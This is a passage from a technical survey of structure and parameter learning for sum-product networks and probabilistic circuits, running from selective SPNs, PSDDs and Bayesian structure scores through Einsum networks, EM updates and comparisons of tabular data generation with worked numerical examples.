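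ID-SPN's speed advantage over WinMine grew with the number of unknown variables. When the query covered 10% of the variables, ID-SPN took 159 milliseconds on average and WinMine took 203. When it covered 90%, they took 171 and 2,021 milliseconds. ID-SPN's exact inference took nearly the same time for every query size, while WinMine's sampling slowed down.

### What the likelihood scores leave untested

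Krakovna and Looks criticized the field's reliance on discrete, complete datasets. Even data that was originally richer had been reduced to binary variables, so the benchmark does not test how well a network models continuous measurements or learns from incomplete records. The test rows also come from the same source as the training rows, so a high score is weak evidence of how a network will behave when a sensor fails or the population changes.

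Average log-likelihood is also insensitive to errors about rare events. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1%, and an otherwise correct model gives it 0.01%. The model's expected log-likelihood is only about 0.0014 lower per row than it would be with the true probability. The published ID-SPN comparison rounds scores to the nearest 0.01, so an error of this size would usually not show up in the scores.

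## Choosing a structure by a score for the whole network

Trapp, Peharz and colleagues objected in *Bayesian Learning of Sum-Product Networks* (2019) that LearnSPN and its variants have no stated global objective, and so don't define what makes one structure better than another. A useful score must also penalize complexity, because further splits can always raise the training likelihood. It must be quick to compute too, because a search may compare thousands of candidates.

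### Weights from counts

Peharz, Gens and Domingos (2014), in *Learning Selective Sum-Product Networks*, restricted the search to deterministic, or "selective", networks. Determinism makes the MPE easy to find, and it also gives the best weights directly. For a complete row of data, at most one child of each sum node is non-zero, so the network's output is a single product of weights and leaf values. Multiplying over all the rows gives

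likelihood = (leaf values) · Π_S Π_i w_{S,i}^{n_{S,i}}

where n_{S,i} is the number of rows that reach sum node S and continue to its child i. The logarithm splits into a separate part for each sum node, Σ_i n_{S,i} · ln w_{S,i}. The weights of a node must add up to 1, and under that condition its part is largest when n_{S,i}/w_{S,i} is the same for every child. The best weights are therefore ratios of counts:

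w_{S,i} = n_{S,i} / n_S

If 100 of 1,000 patients are infected, the root weights in the clinic's network are 0.1 and 0.9. In a non-deterministic network, the log-likelihood does not split into separate terms for each sum node's weights, so fitting them takes an iterative method such as EM.

The same separation reduces the computation needed to test a change to the structure. Suppose a search on these 1,000 patients starts with infection, fever and test result as independent variables, and 170 patients have a fever. Fever's part of the log-likelihood is 170 ln 0.17 + 830 ln 0.83, or −455.9. If the search makes fever depend on infection, and 80 of the 100 infected patients and 90 of the 900 others have a fever, that part becomes 80 ln 0.8 + 20 ln 0.2 + 90 ln 0.1 + 810 ln 0.9, or −342.6. The gain is 113.3. The parts for infection and test result stay the same, so the search need not recompute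 them. It can also store the gain and reuse it until another change affects the same nodes.

The score is the log-likelihood minus λ times a count of the computation needed for inference. Each edge below a sum node adds 2 to the count, and each edge below a product node adds 1. In the example, with each variable's distribution written as a sum node over two indicators, the change raises the count from 15 to 22. The search accepts the change if λ is below 113.3/7, or about 16.

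The search has two moves, a split, as in the example, and a merge, which can undo a split. Peharz and colleagues proved that these moves can turn any network in their class into any other. The search is still greedy, so it can stop at a local optimum. The class is also limited to trees in which each sum node branches on the values of one observed variable, so a sum node cannot represent a hidden cluster.

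They tested the method on the 20 benchmark datasets, starting with λ = 100 and halving it whenever the search stalled. The selective networks had a significantly better test likelihood than LearnSPN's networks on six datasets and a significantly worse one on three. ID-SPN was significantly better than the selective networks on 15 datasets and worse on four. The longest run took 18 hours.

Trapp and colleagues objected that this score has no sound principle behind it. The user has to tune λ on validation data. The search also returns only one network, with no measure of how close the alternatives' scores were.

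### Learning under a logical constraint

A probabilistic sentential decision diagram (PSDD) is a deterministic, structured-decomposable circuit over yes-or-no variables. Its graph can encode a logical constraint, such as "there is a rainbow exactly when there is both rain and sun", by giving every violation a probability of zero. Researchers had previously compiled the graph from the constraint and learned only the weights from data. *Learning the Structure of Probabilistic Sentential Decision Diagrams* (Liang, Bekker and Van den Broeck) introduced LearnPSDD, the first algorithm to learn the graph from data too.

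LearnPSDD needs a vtree before it can start. If the constraint does not supply one, the algorithm looks for groups of variables with little mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero for independent groups:

MI(X, Y) = Σ p(x, y) · ln( p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) )

For large groups this sum has exponentially many terms, so the algorithm uses the average over pairs of single variables, one from each group. It can work from the top, repeatedly splitting the variables into halves with a low average, or from the bottom, pairing the most dependent variables first and then pairing the pairs. On Plants, a dataset of plant habitats, the bottom-up vtree gave a better fit with fewer parameters and less training time. Liang and colleagues suggest that most dependencies involve only a few variables, which makes the lowest levels of the vtree the most important.

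The search then applies two operations. In a PSDD, each child of a sum node has a logical condition, and no two of these conditions can be true at once. A "split" replaces a child whose condition is β with two children, one for "β and A" and one for "β and not A". A "clone" copies a node that has several parents and moves some of those parents to the copy, so that the two versions can have different weights.

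Neither operation changes which inputs are possible, because "β and A" and "β and not A" together cover exactly the cases that β covered, and a clone has the same condition as its original. Liang and colleagues proved that the constraint at the root therefore still holds after any sequence of these operations. Smoothing also preserves the constraint, because it only adjusts the weights of branches that exist. When LearnSPN clustered the eight-row dataset, add-one smoothing gave a probability of 28% to combinations in which A and B differ, whereas a PSDD built with the constraint A = B would give them zero.

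At each step the algorithm chooses the operation with the largest gain in log-likelihood per unit of added size. It stops when the likelihood of validation data no longer improves or when it reaches a limit on time or size.

With up to 24 hours per dataset, LearnPSDD matched or beat Dennis and Ventura's greedy search on only 5 of the 20 benchmark datasets. Mixtures of PSDDs did at least as well as single PSDDs on 17 datasets. These mixtures had fewer parameters than LearnSPN networks with merged subtrees on 14 datasets but fitted better on only 6. On Plants, for example, the mixture had 13,951 parameters and a log-likelihood of −13.79, while the merged network had 47,802 and −12.69.

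Liang and colleagues tested the value of constraints on two datasets with multi-valued variables, Adult and CoverType. They replaced each variable with one yes-or-no variable per value, with the constraint that exactly one of these is true.

| Dataset | Structure from data only | Structure from constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −18.41 | −14.14 | −12.86 |
| CoverType | −14.39 | −8.81 | −7.32 |

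The constraint accounts for most of the improvement. But an ordinary SPN leaf with one probability per value already prevents a variable from taking two values at once, so the comparison does not show an advantage over SPNs with such leaves. The case for PSDDs is stronger when a constraint ties many variables together, such as the requirement that they form a valid ranking.

In *Learning probabilistic sentential decision diagrams under logic constraints by sampling and averaging*, Geh and Mauá (2021) found that learning from constraints in large domains had received little attention. They generated many PSDDs at random, averaged them, and reported state-of-the-art performance on many tasks. A structure's weight in such an average or mixture is not the probability that the structure is right.

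### Averaging over the weights

A Bayesian score replaces the best weights with an average over all possible weights:

p(data | structure) = ∫ p(data | weights, structure) · p(weights | structure) d(weights)

An unnecessary split adds weights, and most settings of those weights fit the data badly, which lowers the average. The score therefore penalizes complexity without a λ. Yang, Gala and Peharz (2023), in *Bayesian Structure Scores for Probabilistic Circuits*, showed that the integral has an exact solution for deterministic circuits. With a Dirichlet prior, the standard prior for weights that add up to 1, each sum node contributes the factor

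Γ(α) / Γ(n + α) · Π_i Γ(n_i + α_i) / Γ(α_i)

where n_i is the count for child i, α_i is a pseudo-count from the prior, and n and α are their totals. Γ extends the factorial, with Γ(k) = (k − 1)! for whole numbers. For two children and α_i = 1, the factor is n_1! · n_2! / (n + 1)!.

In the eight-row dataset, A and B are always equal, and each is 1 in four rows. If the network models them as independent, each contributes a factor of 4! · 4!/9! = 1/630 to the score. Making B depend on A changes B's factor to (4! · 0!/5!)² = 1/25, which raises the score by a factor of 25.2. A and C are independent in the data, and making C depend on A changes C's factor from 1/630 to (2! · 2!/5!)² = 1/900, which lowers the score. With fitted weights, the likelihood for A and C would be the same with or without this dependence.

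These scores can be used to calculate how probable each structure is. If the two structures for A and B were equally probable beforehand, the data would give the link a probability of 25.2/26.2, or 96%. But Yang and colleagues used the score to choose a single structure. They searched over cutset networks, which are decision trees that branch on observed variables and end in Chow–Liu trees. Their algorithm keeps adding the best branch it finds until no branch improves the score, so it needs no validation data.

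They also tested the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which subtracts (ln N)/2 from the log-likelihood for each parameter, where N is the number of rows. An earlier use of BIC for cutset networks did not count the parameters inside the Chow–Liu trees, so it penalized complexity too little.

On most of the 20 datasets, no competing method both trained faster and fit better than these two. The Bayesian score averages over the weights, but it can still choose badly when data are scarce. On BBC, a dataset of news stories with 1,058 variables and fewer than 2,000 training rows, its network had a test log-likelihood of −320.05, compared with −268.86 for BIC and −259.87 for the original cutset algorithm.

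Mixtures of these networks fitted better than single ones on all 20 datasets. On black-and-white images of handwritten digits, a mixture of 300 networks with 470,000 parameters scored −103.95. An Einsum network, a large circuit whose structure is fixed in advance, scored −113.55 with 1.2 million parameters and −99.82 with 84 million. The components of such a mixture represent different kinds of image rather than uncertainty about the structure. That uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate.

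### Sampling which variables go where

The integral has no closed form for non-deterministic networks. As Peharz notes, Bayesian methods partly conflict with tractability, because an ordinary SPN gives exact marginals but its Bayesian version does not. Trapp and colleagues had therefore used sampling.

Their method separates the graph from the scopes of its nodes. The graph is fixed, like the layout of a neural network. Wherever it divides variables among the children of product nodes, a label assigns each variable to one child. For variables A, B and C and two children, the labels 1, 1, 2 send A and B to the first child and C to the second. In the tree-shaped layouts they used, every choice of labels gives a smooth, decomposable network, so the sampler never has to reject an invalid structure. A part of the graph that receives no variables outputs 1 and has no effect.

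The sampler alternates between two steps:

1. With the labels fixed, it assigns each row to one child at every sum node, then draws new weights and leaf parameters given those assignments.
2. With the parameters fixed, it redraws the labels one at a time. The probability of sending a variable to child k is proportional to (β + m_k) times the likelihood of the data under that choice, where m_k is the number of other variables already there and β comes from the prior.

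After 5,000 steps to settle, Trapp and colleagues used 10,000 samples for their predictions. Each sample is a complete SPN, and the prediction is the average of their outputs:

p(x | data) ≈ (1/T) · Σ_t S_t(x)

Like a bagged ensemble, this average is a single SPN, so its marginals and conditionals reflect uncertainty about the structure. It takes T times as much computation as one of its component networks.

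The average can still hide disagreement among the sampled networks. If half of them give an infection a probability of 0.1 and the other half give 0.9, the average is 0.5, the same as if they all gave 0.5. To tell these cases apart, a user has to look at each network's answer. The samples also cover only structures that fit the chosen graph, which Trapp and colleagues selected by a grid search.

The table compares test log-likelihoods for single networks from each search method and for the Bayesian average.

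| Dataset | LearnSPN | Selective | LearnPSDD | Cutset, Bayesian score | Bayesian average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | −12.98 | −12.97 | −14.93 | −13.71 | −12.68 |
| Netflix | −57.33 | −57.98 | −58.92 | −58.82 | −56.31 |
| Accidents | −30.04 | −26.88 | −34.13 | −30.57 | −34.10 |
| DNA | −82.52 | −80.44 | −89.11 | −87.64 | −92.95 |
| BBC | −250.69 | −259.35 | −260.83 | −320.05 | −249.70 |
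| Ad | −19.73 | −16.94 | −30.49 | −15.68 | −63.80 |

The Bayesian average beat LearnSPN on 16 of the 20 datasets. On the other four, which include Accidents, DNA and Ad, it was worse by between 4 and 44. Networks with random structures, tested in the same experiments, also fell well behind LearnSPN on those four. The Bayesian average and the random networks use the same kind of layout, so the layout may be the cause, rather than the averaging. Selective networks did well on all four, which suggests that branching on observed variables suits these data. No score was best on every dataset, and each method searches a different class of networks, so the table does not separate the effect of the score from the effect of the network class.

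Sampling is also slow, because the usual method evaluates the whole network for every row at every step. *Top-Down Bayesian Posterior Sampling for Sum-Product Networks* (Yokoi and Sato, 2024) describes a faster method, which uses the current counts to propose a path through the network, evaluates only the leaves on that path, and then accepts or rejects the proposal. On one dataset of computer activity, with four children per sum node, this reduced the time per step from 588 seconds to 11.7. At those speeds, 5,000 steps would take 16 hours instead of 34 days. But the method samples only the parameters, and Yokoi and Sato warn that frequent changes to the structure could reduce the speedup.

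### Training a model to write circuits

All of these searches start from scratch on each dataset. *SymCircuit* (Ju, 2026) instead trains a Transformer to generate a circuit as a sequence of tokens, each standing for a sum node, a product node or a leaf. A grammar blocks any token that would break smoothness or decomposability. The Transformer first learns to imitate circuits from LearnSPN, then improves through reinforcement learning, which gives higher rewards to circuits that fit the data better.

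The training objective for the policy π, the distribution from which the Transformer draws circuits, is

average reward − α · KL(π ‖ P0)

The reward R(S) of a circuit S is its average log-likelihood per training row with fitted parameters, and P0 is the policy after imitation. The second term keeps π from collapsing onto a single circuit. The best possible policy is

π*(S) ∝ P0(S) · exp(R(S)/α)

With N training rows and α = 1/N, the exponential equals the likelihood of the whole dataset, and Ju equates π* with the exact Bayesian posterior over structures. This holds only if the likelihood at the fitted weights replaces the likelihood averaged over weights. In the eight-row dataset, the example of A and C showed that adding an unnecessary dependence does not lower the fitted likelihood, so any preference for simple circuits has to come from P0 or the grammar.

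The experiments also used values of α far from 1/N. For the survey dataset NLTCS, which has 16,181 training rows, Ju set α to 0.01. A circuit whose average log-likelihood is 0.01 higher is then favoured by a factor of e, or about 2.7. With α = 1/N the factor would be about 10^70. The trained policy therefore spreads its probability over many circuits whose posterior probability is almost zero.

Most tokens in a circuit follow from earlier ones, so Ju updated the Transformer only on the choice between two and three children at each sum node. With this change, it reached a log-likelihood of −6.139 on NLTCS after 120 circuits, while updating on every token had reached −6.159 after 4,000. The final result was −6.105, slightly below LearnSPN's −6.093 in the same study and further below the −6.03 of the selective networks from 2014. On Plants, the best circuit scored −15.77 after 25 rounds of 6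 to 12 minutes each, compared with about −12.98 for LearnSPN. Scores were still improving when the run ended, but the method has not yet beaten the greedy algorithm it learned from.

SymCircuit gives a measure of uncertainty over structures. Ju drew ten circuits, fitted each one, and calculated the mean and variance of the probabilities they gave to each test row. Structure accounted for 85% of the total variance, far more than the sum weights or the leaves. Because α was so large, this figure probably overstates how uncertain the structure is given the data. The scale of the variance is also unclear, because the reported value is 0.324 and the variance of ten probabilities cannot exceed 0.278. The calculation must have used another quantity, perhaps log-probabilities. An average of the ten circuits would include their disagreement in any marginal or conditional, as in the Bayesian SPN, but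 the experiment measured that disagreement only for complete rows.

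## Training large networks with a structure fixed in advance

In much of the work on large circuits since 2018, researchers no longer search for a structure. They choose a regular layout before training, put hundreds or thousands of nodes in each part of it, and fit only the parameters. They do this mainly for speed. A graphics processor (GPU) is fast when it applies one operation to a large block of numbers, but LearnSPN produces an irregular graph in which every node needs its own small calculation. *Einsum Networks* (Peharz, Lang and colleagues, 2020) describes such graphs as sparse, cluttered and poorly matched to standard machine-learning software.

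### Completing faces in 2011

The first SPNs also had a fixed layout, which Poon and Domingos built by hand for their image-completion experiments. They treated every rectangle of pixels as a region and gave it its own sum nodes. For each way of cutting a rectangle into two smaller ones, they added product nodes that each joined a sum node from one part to a sum node from the other. The smallest regions were single pixels, each with a mixture of four bell curves for its brightness.

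A 64-by-64 image contains about 4.3 million rectangles. To reduce this number, Poon and Domingos divided the image into 4-by-4-pixel blocks, cut larger regions only along block boundaries, and allowed finer cuts only inside a block, which leaves about 44,000 rectangles. A d-by-d grid produces 2(d − 1) layers between the root and the leaves, so the 16-by-16 grid of blocks gives 30 layers and the 4-by-4 grid of pixels inside each block gives 6 more, which matches the 36 layers they reported.

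They trained the weights with hard EM. For each training image, every sum node on the selected path added one to the count of its winning child, and the weights were the normalised counts. Afterwards they deleted the edges whose weight was still zero, so the data determined part of the structure. They had also tried gradient descent and ordinary "soft" EM, but in deep networks the updates shrank from layer to layer and the results were poor.

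Researchers hid half of each test face in the Olivetti collection of 400 photographs and measured the mean squared error of the filled-in pixels.

| Hidden half | SPN | Principal components | Most similar training face | Deep Boltzmann machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 942 | 1,076 | 1,527 | 1,866 |
| Bottom | 918 | 1,265 | 1,793 | 2,401 |

Principal component analysis often produced blurred completions, but the SPN's error on the left half was only 12% lower. Training on the faces in Caltech-101 took about six minutes on 20 processors, compared with 30 hours to more than a week for the deep networks of the time. The SPN's layout also encoded the knowledge that neighbouring pixels belong together. Part of its advantage may come from that geometry, which most kinds of data lack.

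### Random layouts

Peharz, Trapp and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Deep Learning using Random Sum-Product Networks*, removed the need for such knowledge by choosing the layout at random. They suspected that deep-learning researchers had ignored SPNs partly because of the restrictions on structure and the unfamiliar training methods, and partly because of a widespread belief that SPNs were weak at prediction. Their model, the RAT-SPN ("random and tensorized"), starts from a region graph, which lists sets of variables and the ways in which each set divides into smaller ones:

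1. Take all the variables as the root region and split them at random into two equal halves.
2. Split each half in the same way, down to a chosen depth D.
3. Return to the root and repeat the whole process R times with new random splits.
4. Put I simple distributions in each of the lowest regions, S sum nodes in each intermediate region, and one sum node per class in the root region.
5. For each split, create a product node for every pair of nodes with one from each half, and make it a child of every sum node in the region above.

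All the children of a sum node cover that node's region, so the network is smooth. The two halves of a split share no variables, so it is also decomposable. Every sum node in a region has the same product nodes as children, so the network shares nodes, unlike the trees from LearnSPN. But when R is greater than 1, the splits do not follow a single vtree, so the guarantees for multiplying circuits do not apply.

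Suppose the data are 28-by-28 images of the ten digits, with D = 2, R = 20 and S = I = 20. Each repetition divides the image into four lowest regions of 196 pixels. With 20 bell curves per pixel and repetition, the leaves have 20 × 20 × 784 = 313,600 means. There are 40 intermediate regions, each with 20 sum nodes over 400 products, which gives 320,000 weights. The ten root nodes each have 20 × 400 = 8,000 children, which adds 80,000 weights. The total is about 714,000 parameters, which a user can adjust by changing D, R, S and I.

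Peharz and colleagues trained these networks with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, on batches of 100 examples. The objective was

λ · (classification loss) + (1 − λ) · (negative log-likelihood per variable).

With λ = 1, training rewards only correct labels, and the network's distribution over images need not resemble the data. Lower values make the network a better model of the images but a somewhat less accurate classifier. They also change how it handles missing and unfamiliar inputs.

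The networks could fit the digit training set as closely as ordinary neural networks, but without regularization they scored below 97% on test digits. Peharz and colleagues therefore adapted dropout, a method that disables random parts of a network during training. They dropped an input to the SPN by summing out that variable, which makes the corresponding leaves output 1. They dropped some children of a sum node by setting their outputs to zero, as if an observation had ruled out the corresponding states of the node's latent variable.

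| Test accuracy (%) | RAT-SPN | Neural network | Neural network without later training refinements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.19 | 98.32 | 98.09 |
| Clothing images | 89.52 | 90.81 | 89.81 |
| Newsgroup posts | 47.8 | 49.05 | 48.81 |

None of these models used the positions of the pixels, so all of them are far from the best image classifiers. Within that restriction, the results are good evidence that SPNs can classify. But the best RAT-SPN for digits had 8.5 million parameters, compared with 2.64 million for the neural network, and RAT-SPNs ran about ten times slower than neural networks of similar size.

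### Fused layers and log-domain arithmetic

Einsum Networks address that slowness. Each region now holds a vector of K distributions, and a product node combines two such vectors, N and N′, by multiplying every entry of one with every entry of the other. The sum nodes above take weighted sums of all K² products:

S_k = Σ_i Σ_j W_kij · N_i · N′_j

Numerical software can compute this expression with a single operation called "einsum", after Einstein's notation for such sums. The operation does not have to store the K² products, and it can process all the regions in a layer at once.

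Multiplying many densities can produce numbers too small for standard double precision. If each of 784 pixels has a density of 0.1, their product is 10^−784, while the smallest positive double-precision number is about 10^−324. Earlier software therefore stored logarithms, which turned each multiplication into an addition. But to compute each weighted sum, it had to convert every product back with an exponential. For K = 40, that requires 64,000 exponentials for each pair of vectors.

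Einsum Networks store the node values as logarithms but keep the weights as ordinary numbers. Let a be the largest entry of log N and a′ the largest entry of log N′. Then

log S_k = a + a′ + log Σ_i Σ_j W_kij · exp(log N_i − a) · exp(log N′_j − a′).

Subtracting the maximum makes the largest exponential in each vector equal to 1, so the sum cannot round to zero if every weight is positive. Suppose log N is (−1000, −1002), log N′ is (−500, −501), and all four weights are 0.25. The exponentials are 1 and 0.135 for the first vector, and 1 and 0.368 for the second. The sum is 0.25 × 1.135 × 1.368 = 0.388, so log S_k is −1500 − 0.946 = −1500.946.

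This takes 2K exponentials instead of K³, or 80 instead of 64,000 for K = 40. The number of multiplications still grows with K³, but GPUs do those efficiently. Peharz and colleagues report savings in time and memory of up to two orders of magnitude over earlier implementations. They could therefore train circuits on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and celebrity faces (CelebA), which they believed nobody had done before.

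Later designs also reduced the number of weights. A "CP" layer multiplies each vector in a pair by its own K-by-K matrix, then multiplies the two results entry by entry. This takes 2K² weights per pair, compared with K³ in the einsum layer. For K = 1,000, that is two million weights instead of a billion.

### Trees chosen by the data

Random splits do not reflect which variables depend on each other, and this can severely hurt performance. In the copying experiments by Zhao and colleagues, a circuit whose vtree paired the wrong positions did no better than uniform guessing. The hidden Chow–Liu tree (HCLT), which Liu and Van den Broeck introduced in 2021, keeps the regular layers but bases the tree on the data.

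The method first finds the Chow–Liu tree of all the variables. It then gives each variable X_i its own latent variable Z_i with K states, connects the latent variables in the shape of the tree, and attaches each X_i to its Z_i:

p(x) = Σ_z Π_i p(z_i | z_parent(i)) · p(x_i | z_i)

In the circuit, each state of a parent becomes a sum node over the K states of its child. Each child state is a product of a leaf for X_i and the sum nodes for the branches below. A link between two latent variables therefore has K² weights. For 784 pixels and K = 64, the 783 links have about 3.2 million weights in total.

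With K = 1 all the variables are independent. Larger values of K let more information pass along each link, so an HCLT can represent much more than the Chow–Liu trees that Vergari and colleagues used as leaves. Finding the tree also takes little computation compared with LearnSPN, because it requires measuring the dependence between each of the 306,936 pairs of pixels only once, whereas LearnSPN tests its variables again in every new block of data. But every product node follows the same tree, so the HCLT has both the guarantees and the limits of a single vtree.

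### The expectation-maximization update

Once the structure is fixed, learning means finding good weights and leaf parameters. If the latent variables were observed, the best weights would be ratios of counts, as in a deterministic network. Expectation maximization (EM) replaces the missing counts with expected counts.

Let S(x) be the root's output for a row x, and S_i and S_j the outputs of a sum node i and its child j. As before, the posterior probability that the selection reaches node i and continues to child j is

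r_ij(x) = w_ij · S_j(x) · (∂S/∂S_i) / S(x).

EM adds these fractions over the data and normalises:

n_ij = Σ_x r_ij(x), new w_ij = n_ij / Σ_k n_ik

This update never lowers the likelihood of the training data. To see why, let c stand for one complete set of choices at the sum nodes, p(x, c) for its joint probability with the row, and q(c) for its posterior under the current weights. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

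ln S(x) = ln Σ_c q(c) · p(x, c)/q(c) ≥ Σ_c q(c) · ln( p(x, c)/q(c) ).

At the current weights, p(x, c)/q(c) equals S(x) for every c, so the two sides are equal. If the weights change while q stays fixed, only the term Σ r_ij(x) · ln w_ij on the right-hand side changes. Summed over the data, this term has the same form as the log-likelihood of a deterministic network, with n_ij in place of the counts, so the normalised n_ij maximise it. The log-likelihood equals this lower bound at the current weights and is never below it, so it rises at least as much as the bound does.

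Suppose the clinic has ten patients whose infection status is unknown. Two have a fever and a positive test, and the other eight have neither. The model's current root weights are 0.1 for infected and 0.9 for uninfected. The posterior probability of infection is 0.941 for each of the first two patients and 0.0026 for each of the others. The expected number of infected patients is 2 × 0.941 + 8 × 0.0026 = 1.90, so the new weight for infected is 0.190. A second update raises it to 0.199, close to the best value.

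### Gradients and small batches

The derivative of ln S(x) with respect to w_ij is S_j(x) · (∂S/∂S_i) / S(x), which is r_ij(x)/w_ij. The expected count is therefore the weight times the gradient of the log-likelihood. This identity, which Peharz and colleagues used in Einsum Networks, lets the automatic differentiation in any machine-learning package do most of the computation in EM.

Gradient training usually writes the weights as w_ij = exp(θ_ij) / Σ_k exp(θ_ik), which keeps them positive and makes them add up to 1. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to θ_ij is then n_ij − w_ij · Σ_k n_ik. For the ten patients, this is 1.90 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.90 for the infected branch. One gradient step of size 1 on the average log-likelihood moves the weight from 0.1 to 0.117, while one EM step moves it to 0.190. EM needs no step size, but gradient descent also works for other objectives, such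 as the classification loss of the RAT-SPN, and for circuits joined to other neural networks.

The 2011 finding that soft EM fails in deep networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the program may have used the paper's faulty formula for the posterior. That formula leaves the weights unchanged, so an experiment that used it would not have tested EM.

Ordinary EM has to process the whole dataset before each update, which is slow for large collections. Einsum Networks therefore use stochastic online EM, which updates after every small batch. A simple form of such an update is

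w ← (1 − η) · w + η · w_batch,

where w_batch comes from an EM update on the batch alone and η is a small step size. If a batch contains only the two patients with a fever and a positive test, a full EM update would raise the weight for infection to 0.94. With η = 0.1, it rises to 0.18.

This form handles rarely used nodes poorly. Suppose the posterior probabilities that the rows in a batch reach a deep sum node add up to 0.02. Normalising turns that small fraction of a row into a complete set of weights, and the update has as much influence as one based on a hundred rows. Averaging the expected counts over many batches before normalising avoids this. The choice between EM and gradients can also depend on software. The recent work on tables described below used a gradient method because its circuit library did not yet include EM.

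### Distillation, PyJuice and Monarch layers

By 2023, Liu, Zhang and Van den Broeck had found that the likelihood of large circuits levelled off as parameters were added, which suggested that training was failing to use the extra capacity. Their remedy, latent variable distillation, takes information from a more expressive but less tractable neural network. For images, a pretrained Transformer turns each patch into a vector. The method then clusters these vectors and uses the cluster numbers as values for the circuit's latent variables.

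Filling in values for the latent variables lets the circuit start from good weights. Training then continues with those variables hidden again, so the finished model is still an ordinary circuit with exact marginals. The clinic's model would also start from better weights if someone supplied a guess at each patient's infection status. Liu and colleagues reported substantial gains on images and text, and image likelihoods competitive with some variational autoencoders and normalizing flows.

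PyJuice, a software package from 2024, changes how a circuit is computed without changing the model. It groups the circuit's edges into blocks that a GPU can process as small dense matrices, even when the layers are less regular than those of an Einsum Network. Its developers reported that it trains circuits one to two orders of magnitude faster than earlier packages and uses two to five times less GPU memory.

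Monarch layers, which Zhang, Dang and colleagues applied to circuits in 2025, change the weights themselves. They replace a dense K-by-K matrix with the product of two sparse ones, each made of √K blocks of size √K by √K, and reorder the entries in between. This reduces the number of weights from K² to 2K^1.5. For K = 4,096, that is a reduction from 16.8 million to about 524,000, a factor of 32. Every input can still influence every output, because the reordering sends the outputs of each block to all the blocks of the second matrix. Zhang and colleagues reported better likelihoods than earlier tractable models on text and images, and the same likelihood with substantially less training computation. Neither method removes the limits on which distributions a circuit can represent compactly.

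### Images and text

Better likelihoods have not produced convincing pictures. In the March talk *Tabular Data Generation with Probabilistic Circuits*, Ponsford (2026) showed samples from a circuit trained on ImageNet-32, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, and said they "are not good". Ponsford added that it was unclear what further improvements in likelihood were achieving.

The usual score for images is bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, so a reduction of 0.01 bits per dimension makes a typical image about 1.8 billion times as probable under the model. A circuit can achieve this by predicting fine local variation in colour slightly better, even if its samples look no more like recognisable objects. Circuits are useful for exact inference about images, but some neural generators are better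 at producing realistic pictures.

On text, circuits are behind even small Transformers, as Zhao and colleagues found, partly because circuits average probabilities instead of combining scores.

### Tables

Tables have fewer variables than images and often mix numbers with categories. In *A Sobering Look at Tabular Data Generation via Probabilistic Circuits*, Scassola, Ponsford and colleagues (2026) tested a circuit called TabPC on seven public tables with 12,330 to 101,766 rows. They built its tree from a Chow–Liu tree, used CP layers with 512 to 4,096 units, and fitted the parameters with RAdam, a form of gradient descent. The leading competitors were TabSyn and TabDiff, two diffusion models for tables.

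Much of the work concerns how to measure success. One common test is to train a classifier to distinguish generated rows from real ones. If A is the probability that the classifier rates a random generated row as more likely to be generated than a random real one, the score is 2 − 2A when A is at least 0.5, and 1 otherwise. A score of 1 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 0 means it separates the two kinds of row perfectly.

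Earlier comparisons used logistic regression as the classifier, which is too weak for this purpose. Scassola and colleagues proved that a model that treats all columns as independent reaches an expected score of 1 as the data grow, because logistic regression cannot separate two datasets with the same column averages. On Adult, a table of census records, this trivial model scored 1.0 with logistic regression but only 0.016 with XGBoost, a strong method based on decision trees. On News, a table about online articles, switching to XGBoost reduced TabDiff's score from 0.94 to 0.03.

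With the stronger test, TabPC beat the diffusion models on four of the seven tables. It also beat them on four of seven when measured on how well the generated data preserve dependencies between pairs of columns. TabDiff was slightly better on most tables at covering the full variety of the real data. TabPC trained 10 to 100 times faster. Its scores varied widely between tables, from 0.89 on Adult to 0.28 on Default, a table of credit-card clients, and 0.11 on News.

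Preparing the data made a large difference. TabPC reshapes each numerical column so that its values follow a bell curve. It also records unusually common values, such as zero, in a separate category and treats the number itself as missing. The circuit can handle these missing numbers exactly because it can sum out any variable. With neither step, TabPC scored 0.008 on Adult. Reshaping alone raised the score to 0.754, and both steps together raised it to 0.891. On Diabetes, a table of hospital records, neither step helped. Depth seems to matter less than this preparation, since a single sum node with 20,000 components reached 0.773 on Adult, where TabDiff scored about 0.85.

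For tables, likelihood is also a useful guide to sample quality. Across settings of TabPC, a better likelihood on validation data was associated with a better score on the XGBoost test, so a user can choose among circuits without generating any rows. When Scassola and colleagues presented the work at a conference in August 2026, they concluded that circuits gave "competitive or superior performance" with a fraction of the computation.

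### A second comparison on tables

A later study supports that claim only in part. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues, November 2026) compares models on 29 tables. Five are larger tables that Scassola and colleagues had also used, and the other 24 have at most 2,000 rows. Besides diffusion models, the comparison includes TabPFN and TabICL, two Transformers that were pretrained on synthetic tables and can generate a new table column by column without further training.

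Their generation score is 0 for a model with independent columns and 1 for real data. It averages the results of the XGBoost test, the measure of pairwise dependence, and a test of usefulness, in which a classifier trained on generated rows is applied to real ones. The table shows each model at the setting with the best combined score for prediction and generation.

| Model | XGBoost test, larger tables | Usefulness, larger tables | Generation score, larger tables | Generation score, small tables |
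|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 0.793 | 0.838 | 0.870 | 0.676 |
| TabDiff | 0.734 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.690 |
| TabSyn | 0.725 | 0.852 | 0.861 | 0.843 |
| TabPFN | 0.591 | 0.847 | 0.813 | 0.920 |
| TabICL | 0.652 | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.934 |

On the larger tables, the circuit was the best generator in this comparison by a small margin, but it lost that lead when TabDiff trained for longer. TabDiff's generation score reached 0.90 after 4,000 passes through the data, using about five times as much computation as the largest circuit. A circuit with 256 units reached 0.87 with roughly a thousandth of TabDiff's computation, and in 20 seconds instead of 650. The evidence that circuits save a lot of computation and time is therefore stronger than the evidence that they generate better samples.

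d'Hondt and colleagues tested their own program, which used the HCLT layout in place of CP layers, rather than TabPC itself. They prepared the data the same way for all the models, reshaping the numerical columns but leaving out the separate treatment of frequent values that had raised TabPC's score on Adult from 0.754 to 0.891. The comparison may therefore understate what TabPC can do on such tables. With only five larger tables, differences of a few hundredths are also uncertain.

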